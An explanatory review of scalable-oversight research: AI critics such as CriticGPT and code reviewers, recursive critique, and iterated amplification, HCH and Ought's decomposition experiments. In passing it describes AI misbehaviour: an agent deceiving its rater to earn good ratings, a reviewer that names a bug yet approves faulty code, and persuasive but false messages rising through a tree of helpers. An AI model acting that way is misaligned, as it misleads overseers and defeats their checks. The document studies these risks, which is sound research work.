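A gap between generating and explaining would be more dangerous. If a model can write good answers but cannot explain what is wrong with some worse ones, people who rely on its criticisms will reward the worse answers too. Training will then favour answers whose flaws nobody can point out.

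### Critics for code

Two years later OpenAI trained a critic on a task closer to its daily work. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a question and ChatGPT's answer and comments on problems in the answer. They trained it with RLHF, which first required a way for contractors to tell a good critique from a bad one:

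1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They were asked to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts.
2. The same contractors ranked several critiques of the altered code. They knew where the bug was, so they could easily see which critiques had caught it.
3. The rankings trained a reward model and then the critic, as they had for InstructGPT.

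For comparison, other contractors reviewed code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. On code containing ChatGPT's own errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' weaker results mostly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, and add that some people could surely outperform CriticGPT.

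CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques included more real bugs and more invented ones. To control this tradeoff, the researchers generated 28 critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest total of reward-model score and a bonus for each passage it commented on. A larger bonus produced more thorough critiques with more false claims. Nobody knew which balance would be best for training, because finding out would have meant repeating the process for each setting.

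Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the bad ones were about as thorough as the model alone and reported fewer invented bugs. They were more thorough than contractors working without it, but also reported more invented bugs and trivial complaints.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of them not about code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave only 6% of answers a similarly low rating. Some of that difference must come from the critic selecting suspicious answers, since the separate check was not limited to answers the critic had flagged.

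A more direct test gave a weaker result. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a former OpenAI researcher describes an experiment in which people judged whether a model's program was correct without running it or writing tests. People with the critic did better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Catching more bugs may not improve people's verdicts if they also have to deal with false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not train a new ChatGPT on assisted judgements, and they warn that a critic could introduce its own consistent biases into the training data.

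### Code reviewers in everyday use

By late 2025 OpenAI had deployed a successor to CriticGPT. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes this reviewer, which can search a whole software project and run its code, whereas CriticGPT was given only short programs. In October 2025 the new reviewer handled more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company.

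The developers accepted that it would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. They wanted each comment to be worth more than it costs the programmer. If *p* is the chance that a comment is correct, *S* the saving from catching a real bug, *V* the cost of checking the comment and *F* the harm done by a false alarm, the comment's expected value is:

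$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct saves an average of 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes. At 10%, the average is 6 − 5 − 9 = −8 minutes, so the reviewer should leave the comment out. For training, OpenAI uses separate automatic checks that prioritize catching bugs over avoiding false alarms, since a false alarm there takes up nobody's time.

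At OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% for comments on changes written entirely by Codex, the company's programming agent, and 53% for changes written by people. The reviewer also found many known serious bugs using a small fraction of the computing it took to write the code. This supports the assumption that checking is easier than producing, though only for bugs that people had already found. When the reviewer had less computing, its performance fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. The reviewer and Codex are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots, although Trębacz and colleagues saw no sign so far that oversight was weakening.

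A reviewer can also describe a bug and approve the code anyway. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 28 faulty changes at one setting, and it named the fault in 16 of those reviews. It may have judged that the task did not require the faulty behaviour to work. Someone who read the review would learn of the problem, but training that used only the verdict would reward the faulty code.

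Present-day AI critics do best where they can check a claim against code or facts. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared three AI reviewers with people who had reviewed instruction files for programming agents. The AI reviewers raised at most 5 to 7% of the human reviewers' concerns about outdated facts, factual mistakes and instructions that would not run. In the category that depended most on judgement, the best AI reviewer raised 2.2%. Authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three AI reviewers missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one caught, so the missed concerns were not trivial. These figures exclude valid problems that only the AI reviewers noticed.

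Leike and colleagues' example of judging a research paper has a parallel in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which scientists compared AI and human reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for finding discrepancies between a paper and its code. One added that the AI reviewers had outdone the human reviewers only in this respect.

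### Training better critics, and checking them

Rewarding a critic for helpfulness does not reliably make it accurate. When *Critique-RL* (2025) rewarded a critic only for helpful feedback, its feedback became more useful for improving answers, but it remained poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, and training sometimes collapsed as a result. Training in two stages produced steady gains in both abilities.

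A critic may not need to be as capable as the model it criticises. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), weaker models wrote critiques, the researchers filtered out the unhelpful ones, and a stronger model improved over successive rounds of training on the rest. The weak critics did not have to solve the task or judge the whole answer. This result is encouraging for human oversight, since people would eventually be the weaker party, but the critics in these experiments were models.

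The work described so far uses a single level of assistance. McAleese and colleagues call critique only the first step of recursive reward modelling and say they do not know when a further step would be appropriate. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether critiques of critiques are even easier to judge than critiques. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice exam questions. Some participants answered directly, while others first saw two answers, two critiques of those answers, or two critiques of the critiques. The table shows how often participants' final answers were correct.

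| Who wrote the material | Answering directly | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, school mathematics | 66% | 83% | 91% | 94% |
| People, English reading | 49% | 58% | 61% | 67% |
| Small AI model, harder mathematics | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Larger AI model, harder mathematics | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| Small AI model, harder English reading | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |

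With human work, accuracy rose at every level, and people took at most about a minute longer per question. Part of the gain came from the extra work that each level builds on. In mathematics, judging critiques gave 91% accuracy, compared with 82% for a majority vote among direct answers that took similar effort. In English, a vote among first-level critiques did nearly as well as judging critiques.

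With AI-written work, most of the gain came from the first level or two. Accuracy was slightly lower at the third in all three cases, though the drops were small enough to be due to chance. AI models did poorly when they did the higher-level judging themselves, which is a problem for a method that hands more of the evaluation to AI at each step. The experiment also did not reward anyone for a misleading critique, so it cannot show how well the levels would work under training.

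*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used a second level of evaluation in training. One model learned to find faults in mathematical proofs, and a further check tested whether the reported faults were real, which largely removed invented ones. The researchers then rewarded the model that wrote the proofs for finding and fixing its own mistakes. As its proofs became harder to check, they used more computing for verification and turned the results into new training labels, without human annotation. The system did very well on competition mathematics. The checks at each level relied on the rules of proof, whereas the assistants in Leike and colleagues' proposal would also have to help with matters of judgement, such as whether a novel's characters develop well.

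## Iterated amplification: the procedure and the 2018 experiment

In iterated amplification, copies of a model help a person do a task, and the model then learns to give the team's answer by itself. Recursive reward modelling instead uses assistants to help a person judge work that another agent has finished. Paul Christiano developed iterated amplification in blog posts from 2014 onwards, before the first experiments in 2018.

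### From approval-directed agents to HCH

In December 2014 Christiano proposed "approval-directed" AI systems as an alternative to systems that are given a goal. In his example, before each step, an AI system called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh thought about it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano expected errors in the design of such a system to do less damage than a wrongly specified goal. For example, if Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would work carelessly, and Hugh would soon notice.

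*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), a blog post, compares this with rewarding an agent for good ratings after the fact. An agent that wants a good rating later can get one by deceiving the rater. Arthur judges each plan by what Hugh would think of it now, and Hugh would disapprove of a plan to deceive him. The post describes iterated amplification as a dead end but says approval-directed agents may have merit.

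The drawback is that Arthur can only do what looks good to both him and Hugh. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh considered strong, even if Arthur could find better ones. To address this, Christiano proposed starting with a simple agent and a simple overseer and improving both in parallel, which required a way to improve the overseer.

In January 2016 Christiano described an ideal arrangement in which a person, Hugh, has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could use the machine himself. When Hugh asks it something, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano named this arrangement HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", after the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a recursive acronym.

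For example, a Hugh deciding whether a company should open a second factory might ask one copy about demand and another about building costs. The copy working on costs might ask others about land, machinery and wages. Each copy does a small part of the thinking, and the copies below the first Hugh don't need to know the original question.

Nobody can build HCH, because the tree of copies never ends. Christiano meant it as a definition, and considered it his best way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely. He also defined buildable versions. In one, a learning algorithm predicts what Hugh would say after consulting that same algorithm's predictions. Such a system cannot be more capable than the algorithm itself, and Christiano did not know whether it would be as capable.

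### Amplifying a weak policy

Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) describes how to approach HCH in steps. He wrote the post as a PhD student at Berkeley, with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, lists the institute's recommended grant of $50,000 for Christiano's project on human oversight.

Amplification starts with a policy A, which can be any rule that turns inputs into outputs. The problem is to use A many times to produce a better policy, which Christiano writes as A⁺. The procedure is allowed to be extremely slow. He suggests a time limit of one day and an A that runs in one second, which allows 86,400 calls in a row.

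His example is the question of whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. Asked directly, A replies that it doesn't know. A person who can consult A asks smaller questions instead:

1. How do you measure solubility? By how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water.
2. How much salt dissolves in a litre of water? 360 grams.
3. How much sugar does? 2 kilograms.

The person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble as salt. A supplied every fact the person used but could not have combined them itself.

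Amplification can be repeated, starting from a policy ∅ that does nothing. Then ∅⁺ is what a person can do alone within the time limit, ∅⁺⁺ is what a person can do with helpers as capable as ∅⁺, and so on. Under some technical assumptions, the sequence approaches a fixed policy that Christiano describes as very similar to HCH. If everyone consults two helpers, *n* rounds take the work of 2ⁿ − 1 people, which is 1,023 people for ten rounds. This makes amplification impractical on its own, so each round needs a second step that trains a fast model to reproduce the slow team's answers.

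Christiano also asked which policies a chain of amplifications can reach from ∅. He used the word "obstruction" for a dividing line that no amplification can cross. For example, suppose someone's brain contains a random rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits, and the only way to learn the rule's value for a string is to read the string to that person at one bit per second. If each amplification lasts *N* seconds, no number of copies or rounds can find the value for a string longer than *N* bits. He thought that some obstructions, such as not knowing complex facts about human values, would do little harm, because an agent with only a basic understanding of what people want could stay under their control and learn the rest later.

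In slides for a January talk, Christiano (2017) said he aimed to produce aligned versions of whatever AI systems actually work. He warned that if researchers can't do this, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment. He pointed to ALBA, a program he had written to show how the pieces would fit together. It takes a person as input and returns an agent meant to be much smarter than that person but aligned with them. The learning algorithms it needed did not exist, so the program used stand-ins.

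### The induction argument

In 2018 Ajeya Cotra summarised the scheme under the name iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) and presented it as a way around a tradeoff between safety and capability. A model that closely imitates a person is fairly safe but can do little that the person can't. A model that learns from the eventual results of its actions may become far more capable but may also learn to pursue something its designers did not want.

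Her example is a personal assistant. H trains a first model, A₀, to do the job as H would. A₀ has no new skills, but it works faster than H, and H can run many copies of it. One copy schedules the client's meetings, another decides what to order for lunch, and a third balances the client's budget. H combines their work and makes better decisions than H could make alone. The next model, A₁, learns to reproduce the team's decisions quickly, and H then works with copies of A₁. In general:

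$$A_{t+1} = \text{Distill}(\text{Amplify}(H, A_t))$$

Christiano has said that the rounds should run in parallel with ordinary training and take exactly as long as that training, so they do not have to be separate generations of models.

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he defined an aligned AI system as one that "is trying to do what you want it to do". Suppose you ask a system to paint a wall, and you want it blue. An aligned system tries to paint the wall the colour you want. It may still guess the wrong colour or paint badly, because the definition requires only that it try.

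With this definition, the argument for the scheme is a proof by induction:

1. A₀ is aligned with H.
2. If Aₜ is aligned with H, so is the team of H and many copies of Aₜ.
3. If the team is aligned with H, so is Aₜ₊₁, the model that learns to reproduce the team's work.

If all three conditions hold, A₁ is aligned, so A₂ is too, and so is every later model, however capable. Cotra also lists a condition for capability, which is that at least some people must be able to improve on their assistants' abilities indefinitely by delegating to them.

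The logic is sound, but nobody had shown that amplification or distillation preserves alignment. Safety may also depend heavily on how the model learns from the team. One reader of Cotra's summary thought the scheme safe if each new model imitates the team, but unsafe if it tries to maximise rewards given by the team. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed and acknowledged that it had a huge number of possible problems and missing pieces.

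### The training algorithm

For their experiments, Christiano and colleagues turned the scheme into an algorithm that trains a model to answer questions. It uses these parts:

- *H* is the expert, who can split a question into smaller ones and combine the answers.
- *X* is the model in training.
- Amplify^H(X) is the team of H and several copies of X.
- *H′* is a second model, which learns to imitate H's part in the team.

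To answer a question, H first asks X a subquestion that would help. H reads X's answer and asks the next subquestion, and after a fixed number of subquestions H answers the original question. In OpenAI's example, a person defending a collection of servers and routers could ask about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The person can directly answer the smallest subquestions, such as whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious.

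Asking a person to take part in every training example would be far too expensive, so H′ takes over most of H's work. H′ only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers. The researchers expected this to require much less data than learning the whole task. Four processes then run in parallel:

1. The program draws a question *Q*, and Amplify^H(X) answers it. The program stores a transcript of the original question, every subquestion and its answer, and the final answer: (*Q*, *Q*₁, *A*₁, …, *Q*ₖ, *A*ₖ, *A*).
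2. H′ learns from these transcripts to predict which subquestions H asks and which final answer H gives.
3. The program draws more questions, and Amplify^H′(X), the team with H′ in H's place, answers them. The program stores each question with its final answer.
4. X learns by supervised learning to give those final answers directly.

All four have to continue throughout training. As X improves, its answers change, and H′ has to keep learning how H would respond to them.

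At first X answers at random, so its answers to H's subquestions are useless. H can still answer the simplest questions without help, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into simple ones that X gets right, and X learns to answer the harder questions too. As X improves, the team of H and copies of X can answer still harder questions, and X learns from those answers in turn. This works even if H is inefficient, as long as the team does better than a single copy of X.

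The team splits each question only once, rather than working through a whole tree of subquestions as HCH would, because X has already learned to answer the questions one level down. X is trained only on the questions and the final answers, so it may learn to solve the task in a completely different way from H. Christiano and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since solving a problem piece by piece can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole.

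A short question often concerns a large amount of material, such as a hundred-page design document. X processes all of it, but H sees only a few facts at a time. H gets them by asking what the paper calls primitive questions, which are answered immediately and correctly without X. X can process the material once and then answer many questions about it, which made training roughly ten times faster.

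The researchers added two safeguards against bad answers. If X's answers to the subquestions contradicted one another or did not settle the original question, H returned a question mark instead of guessing. The researchers also used a running average of X's recent versions, instead of the latest version, for the copies of X in the team. Early trials suggested that this made training more stable.

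### Permutation powering by hand

The simplest of the experimental tasks shows how the levels build on one another. A permutation σ is a rule that leads from each item in a set to exactly one item, with no two items leading to the same place. Starting at *x* and following the rule *k* times leads to σᵏ(*x*). The model has to find σᵏ(*x*) for powers up to 63, and H splits the question with two rules, one for even powers and one for odd:

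$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)) \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)))$$

Take five items in a cycle, 1→2→3→4→5→1, and the question σ¹³(1). Since 13 = 2 × 6 + 1, the rule for odd powers turns it into σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(1))):

1. H asks X for σ⁶(1). Six steps from 1 go once around the cycle and one step further, so X should answer 2.
2. H asks X for σ⁶(2), and X should answer 3.
3. H asks the primitive question σ(3) and gets 4.

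H therefore answers 4, which is correct because thirteen steps are two full rounds of five plus three more, and three steps from 1 lead to 4. X then trains on the question σ¹³(1) with the answer 4.

X can help here only if it can already compute sixth powers. It learned to do that when H split them into third powers, as in σ⁶(1) = σ³(σ³(1)) = σ³(4) = 2. H can find a third power without X by looking up three single steps. X therefore learns powers 2 and 3 first, then 4 to 7, then 8 to 15, and so on up to 63. After training, X gives σ⁶³(*x*) directly, whereas H would need 63 lookups to split it into single steps, and every further level would double that number.

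Mistakes also pass from one level to the next. If X wrongly answered 3 for σ⁶(1), H would ask for σ⁶(3), get 4, look up σ(4) and answer 5. X would then train on that wrong answer. If X gets 95% of sixth powers right and its mistakes are independent, both of its answers will be right only about 90% of the time. Christiano and colleagues found that the team was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, and that X was less accurate than the team it was imitating. The losses were small enough for X to learn the task anyway.

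### Results on five tasks

The researchers tested the algorithm on five problems from computer science. A hand-coded program played the part of H.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where do *k* steps from *x* lead? | Find half the power, twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of *x*, defined by a chain of other variables? | Find the values of the two variables that define *x*, then combine them | 6,000 |
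| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of linked points that contains *x*? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from *x* to *y* in a network of one-way links? | Find the first point on the route, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all strings matching a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*0 add up to? | Put 0 in place of the first star, then 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

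Each task began with problems of size 8. The size went up by one, to a maximum of 64, whenever X could reproduce at least 85% of the answers in its training data. For a shortest-path problem, size 64 means 64 points and 128 links.

The shortest-path program broke questions into easier ones and also improved on X's guesses. To find the first point on the route from *x* to *y*, it asked X the same question. It then picked a second candidate, either by asking X again or by choosing a random neighbour of *x*. If both candidates were next to *x*, it asked X how far each was from the destination and returned the closer one. X's first guesses were random, but choosing the better of two candidates made the team's answers slightly better than X's own, and X learned from the team's answers. AlphaZero's search improves on its network's first guesses in a similar way.

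On all five tasks, X became nearly as accurate as a model trained by supervised learning on the true answers, and it needed at most slightly more training steps. The researchers had hoped only to match supervised learning, because their model had less information to learn from.

Supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples with correct answers, which would be too expensive if an expert had to supply them. Amplification made between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H. X still trained on a very large number of questions and answers, but X and H′ produced them. So few calls to H were enough because H′ had little to learn. For example, H always splits a permutation question by the same two rules, whatever the permutation. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more calls, because imitating a real person's decisions might require a high-quality language model.

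Amplification took about twice as much computation per question, because producing the answers took about as much as learning from them. Each answer took between 3 and 10 calls to X and H′, and X trained on it about ten times before the program discarded it. A separate machine produced the answers in parallel, so training took no longer overall.

The experiment shows that a model can learn steadily from a target built from its own earlier answers, without any outside reward. Since the program playing H always split questions correctly, the results cannot show whether people could split up real problems, or whether H′ could learn how they do it. OpenAI had not yet used people because they would have introduced complications, and it described the idea as being at a very early stage.

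A computer could also work out the right answers to the tasks, so the researchers could easily measure accuracy. The method is meant for tasks where nobody can check accuracy this way, and where combining the answers to subquestions often takes value judgements. A person comparing two transit plans, for instance, has to decide which risks are acceptable. Finding the shortest path involves no such judgement, so the experiment tested whether the loop could build up skill but not whether the system would stay aligned as it did so.

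Two further simplifications made the experiment easier than real use would be. First, the researchers chose the training questions so that every subquestion H might ask was also reasonably common in training. For an open-ended task, the designer would have to work out which subquestions would come up. Second, X learned by imitating the team's answers. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead use the team to train a reward model and then have X maximise its scores, which the reader of Cotra's summary had considered unsafe.

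### Follow-up work and overseer errors

In June 2019 a group of researchers outlined three more projects. Two would apply the method to high-school mathematics and to neural networks that learn from the step-by-step workings of ordinary computer programs. The third would let a model spend more computation on harder questions. The group was not working on any of them and was looking for collaborators.

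Christiano and Shlegeris released the code for the 2018 experiment with a warning that nobody should expect it to run. William Saunders, later the lead author of OpenAI's study of AI-written criticisms of summaries, worked with another researcher to fix it. Saunders also added the task of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. With the revised code, a tiny model reached almost 100% accuracy on easy permutation problems after about 4,000 training steps, or about 25 minutes on an ordinary computer.

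In a project funded by Christiano, Saunders's collaborator used this version to study what happens when the overseer makes mistakes. If amplification and distillation reduce the error rate by themselves, the method doesn't need a separate reliability step, such as having several copies answer each question and taking a vote. To test this, the collaborator added errors to the overseer's decisions and varied how often they occurred.

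The resulting report, *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, describes one encouraging result, in which X learned to be more reliable than the team that trained it. In the 2018 experiment, where H made no errors, X had always been less accurate than the team. The author warns that such small experiments yield few insights and that his own mistakes made some other results useless. He had planned to repeat the study with reinforcement learning instead of imitation, and he left alignment research in 2020.

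X probably has this advantage because random errors do not repeat. If the team gets a question wrong one time in ten, and in a different way each time, the right answer is still the one it gives most often, and X learns to predict that answer. X would also learn a mistake that the team made every time.

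## The two assumptions behind amplification: hard tasks can be split, and training preserves alignment

Iterated amplification works only if two assumptions hold. The first is that people can split hard tasks into pieces that copies of a model can do. The second is that each round of training leaves the new model as trustworthy as the team it learned from. The 2018 experiment did not test either assumption.

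### The case for splitting

Ought (2018) describes factored cognition as answering difficult questions by dividing the thinking into small, self-contained pieces that agents can work on without knowing the big picture. A hard physics problem, for example, would become questions that someone could answer without having seen the problem or even knowing that it was about physics. In most real teams, by contrast, everyone knows what the team is working on.

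The pieces have to be small because researchers need many examples of people doing them as training data. They can record people doing ten-minute tasks many thousands of times, but not ten-year ones. If the combined pieces aren't as good as the work other training methods produce, developers will have a reason to use those methods even if they are unsafe. Factored cognition is therefore a question about what an amplified system can do, which is separate from whether it stays aligned.

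Christiano and colleagues sketched how a person might break down a comparison of two transit designs. The person first asks which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The cost question then divides into construction, maintenance, disruption to the city and how to weigh present costs against distant ones. To estimate construction costs, one copy of the model finds comparable projects and another works out how this project differs from them. The person then weighs the answers, with help from more copies if necessary.

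They gave three reasons why coordinating copies of a model should be easier than organising a team of people:

- The collaboration doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the model can still learn from the team.
- The copies can work one after another. Many tasks are hard to do in parallel, which is a problem for a human team in a hurry but not for this method.
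- Training gives each copy no purpose except to solve the problem it receives, so nobody has to manage incentives, office politics or conflicting preferences.

Human organisations have all these difficulties and still often outperform individuals. A team could also take fifty times as long as an expert working alone and still be useful, because only training is slow and the distilled model answers at once.

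### Programming in relay

Buck Shlegeris suggested a game to try the idea on people. Each player would spend ten minutes on a programming problem and then hand over to someone new. His sample problem was to find the smallest cube number whose digits can be arranged to form exactly five cubes. He was 75% confident that he could solve it alone in five hours, but he didn't expect to get far in ten minutes. Before anyone had played, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah predicted that a relay would take more than fifty times as long as one person, or over 250 hours and 1,500 players. He thought a 45-minute problem was much more feasible.

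Ought's main tool, Mosaic, made participants work through a tree of questions and subquestions. Ought built a separate, simpler app for the relay to see how people would split problems without that structure (Ought, 2018). The relay games ran from September to November 2018. According to *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, the groups solved some problems but were less efficient than a single person.

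One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Sometimes reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten-minute turn. The player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was harder, because it often required understanding both the problem and the program. In at least one document, players decided to spend some turns only tidying the notes.

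The alignment researcher John Wentworth later heard a harsher account from another participant, who said that people kept repeating each other's work. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in one turn, with no help from splitting it.

The organiser drew few conclusions, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have been at fault. Amplification also doesn't require the relay to match one person who has unlimited time. The fairer comparison is with one player who has ten minutes, and a relay beats that player whenever it solves a problem too long for a single turn.

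### Judging arguments one step at a time

Ought's next experiment asked whether people could judge an argument if each of them saw only one step. The argument was about a text that the judges had not read. Ought (2020) describes the procedure:

1. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. One example was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations.
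2. The expert built the best case for the claim from subclaims, each supported by quotations from the review.
3. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.
4. Other participants each saw a single step and estimated how likely its claim was, given the evidence.

At least four people judged each step. The researchers combined their estimates using a chosen percentile and threshold. For example, if four judges answered 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails at a threshold of 50%. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed. The researchers also tested simpler arguments, showing judges either the claim alone or the claim with quotations but no subclaims.

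| | Claim alone | Claim and quotations | Claim, subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Correct verdicts | 55% | 65% | 69% |

These are close to the best results the data allow, because the researchers picked the percentile and threshold for each column after seeing the judgements. They chose settings to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true. With other settings, the full arguments gave correct verdicts as little as 55% of the time. The results in the last two columns are also too close to show whether subclaims helped.

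Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. Even when experts had deliberately written a claim to be false, the judges' average estimate of the probability that it was true was usually above 50%.

Some false claims got through because the evidence against them was spread across the review. One was that a film featured high-school activists, supported by quotations about "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties, and mentioned elsewhere that one was a college graduate. No 200-character quotation could make this clear, though the whole review of about 5,000 characters did. In other cases something was missing from the argument, and the second expert couldn't point this out using quotations alone.

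True claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer might spend a long paragraph describing a character's miserable week, and the whole paragraph might convey that the film is good without any sentence saying so. Ought suggested larger trees and rebuttals with written explanations, but had not tried either. Explanations would solve the problem of missing evidence. Larger trees might not help much when the meaning depends on the whole text, because someone still has to work out which parts to combine.

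### Summarising whole novels

Novels have an obvious way to split them. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise entire works of fiction. The team, which included Leike and Christiano, combined splitting with reward modelling:

1. Labellers wrote summaries and compared summaries written by the model. GPT-3 learned first by imitation and then from a reward model.
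2. The model summarised small sections of a book.
3. It then summarised those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book.

Suppose a novel has 100,000 words and the model summarises 1,000 words at a time. It writes 100 short summaries, condenses each group of ten into one, and then condenses the resulting ten into a summary of the whole novel. A labeller who judges the last step can read ten summaries instead of the novel. In the experiment, labellers judged the model's work quickly even though they had not read the books.

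The final summaries were sensible, and for about 5% of books they were as good as summaries written by people. Another model answered questions using only these summaries and achieved competitive results on NarrativeQA, a test about books and film scripts.

This is better evidence for amplification than the relay games, because the work was long, people supplied the training signal, and a model did most of the reading. But the summaries were rarely as good as human ones, and the researchers used the same kind of split for every book. Such a split can lose information that only becomes important later. For example, a model's summary of the first chapter of a detective story may leave out a passing remark about a locked window, because nothing in that chapter shows that it will matter in the last one. No later step can put the remark back.

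### Known and unknown ways to split a task

A model can fail at the steps of a task even when the way to split the task is well known. EleutherAI, a research group, gave GPT-3 nested arithmetic expressions and had it either answer directly or work through them in several steps.

| Levels of nesting | Correct in several steps | Correct when answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% |
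| 3 | 17% | 2% |

Splitting helped at every level, and by a larger factor on harder problems. Accuracy still fell quickly as the problems got harder, because one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. These percentages are out of date, as GPT-3 dates from 2020. By 2025 DeepSeek's proof system could handle competition mathematics, where the rules of proof determine whether each step is valid.

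The programming problems and film reviews had no such rules. People had to work out how to split the work as they went along, and much of the trouble arose at that step. In both the book summaries and the 2018 experiment, the researchers chose the split in advance, so neither result shows that people can find a good split for an unfamiliar problem.

### The infinite bureaucracy

In 2022 Wentworth argued that people generally can't split hard tasks. He compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy, in which everyone has a few minutes and passes on whatever they can't finish. He presented the piece as an uncharitable rant that conveyed his intuitions rather than his considered view. He argued that companies constantly try to split up thinking work and usually do it badly, even though most employees want to help. In his view, it is hard to coordinate people and to find a clean boundary between one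 person's job and the next. He thought anyone with experience of a company should have expected Ought's relay results.

An engineer agreed in the comments. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but in the engineer's experience they have to explain things to each other constantly, until much of their knowledge overlaps. The best solution to a laser problem might be a different algorithm, or finding out that the customer needs something slightly different. The engineer thought that replacing the ten with a hundred people who each spend a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

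Wentworth accepted that some work splits well, such as production on an assembly line. But a safety strategy based on splitting also has to split the subproblems, and the subproblems of those. A single subproblem that people can't split could ruin the result.

He also described how a tree of well-meaning people could give a bad answer. Someone far down the tree might ignore the assigned question and reply with a persuasive argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. The next person may pass it on because it is persuasive, whether or not it is true. A very large tree will contain many such messages, and those that reach the top will have been selected for persuasiveness at every level.

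The researcher Wei Dai replied that, according to economic theory, most of the inefficiency of organisations comes from conflicting interests, which copies of a single person would not have. Wentworth answered that sharing information takes time and effort even when everyone has the same goal. Another commenter gave the example of a shared house during the Covid-19 pandemic, where residents spent hours each week negotiating rules. Although they trusted each other to be honest, the negotiations shrank only when residents could do as they liked but paid a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection, so that each knew how much a risk mattered to the others.

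Shah pointed to other differences between HCH and a real bureaucracy. Developers could work out a good system of cooperation once and use it for every copy of a model, whereas a company has to train each employee. If each agent can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of amplification approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, which could use strategies unavailable to any human organisation. Wentworth accepted the point about cooperation but thought researchers should make it central to their proposals and test it on people. He rejected the point about size, arguing that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

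Ought's players also spent much of each turn reading notes, while a language model can read a long document in seconds. This makes the relay a poor guide to how well copies of a model would work together, though reading quickly doesn't guarantee that a model will find a sensible way to split the work.

Wentworth's objection adds a condition to amplification but doesn't rule it out. A team of copies has to do better than a single copy on every kind of question that matters, including how to split the work. On questions where it can't, the model has nothing more to learn from the team and stops improving. Ought's results suggest that this could happen often when a problem requires considering many details together. If such problems include the ones that matter most for safety, the condition will be hard to meet.

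### Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of optimistic views of alignment, raised different objections in March 2018, and Christiano answered them point by point. Yudkowsky doubted that the good intentions of a team's members would carry over to what the whole team does.

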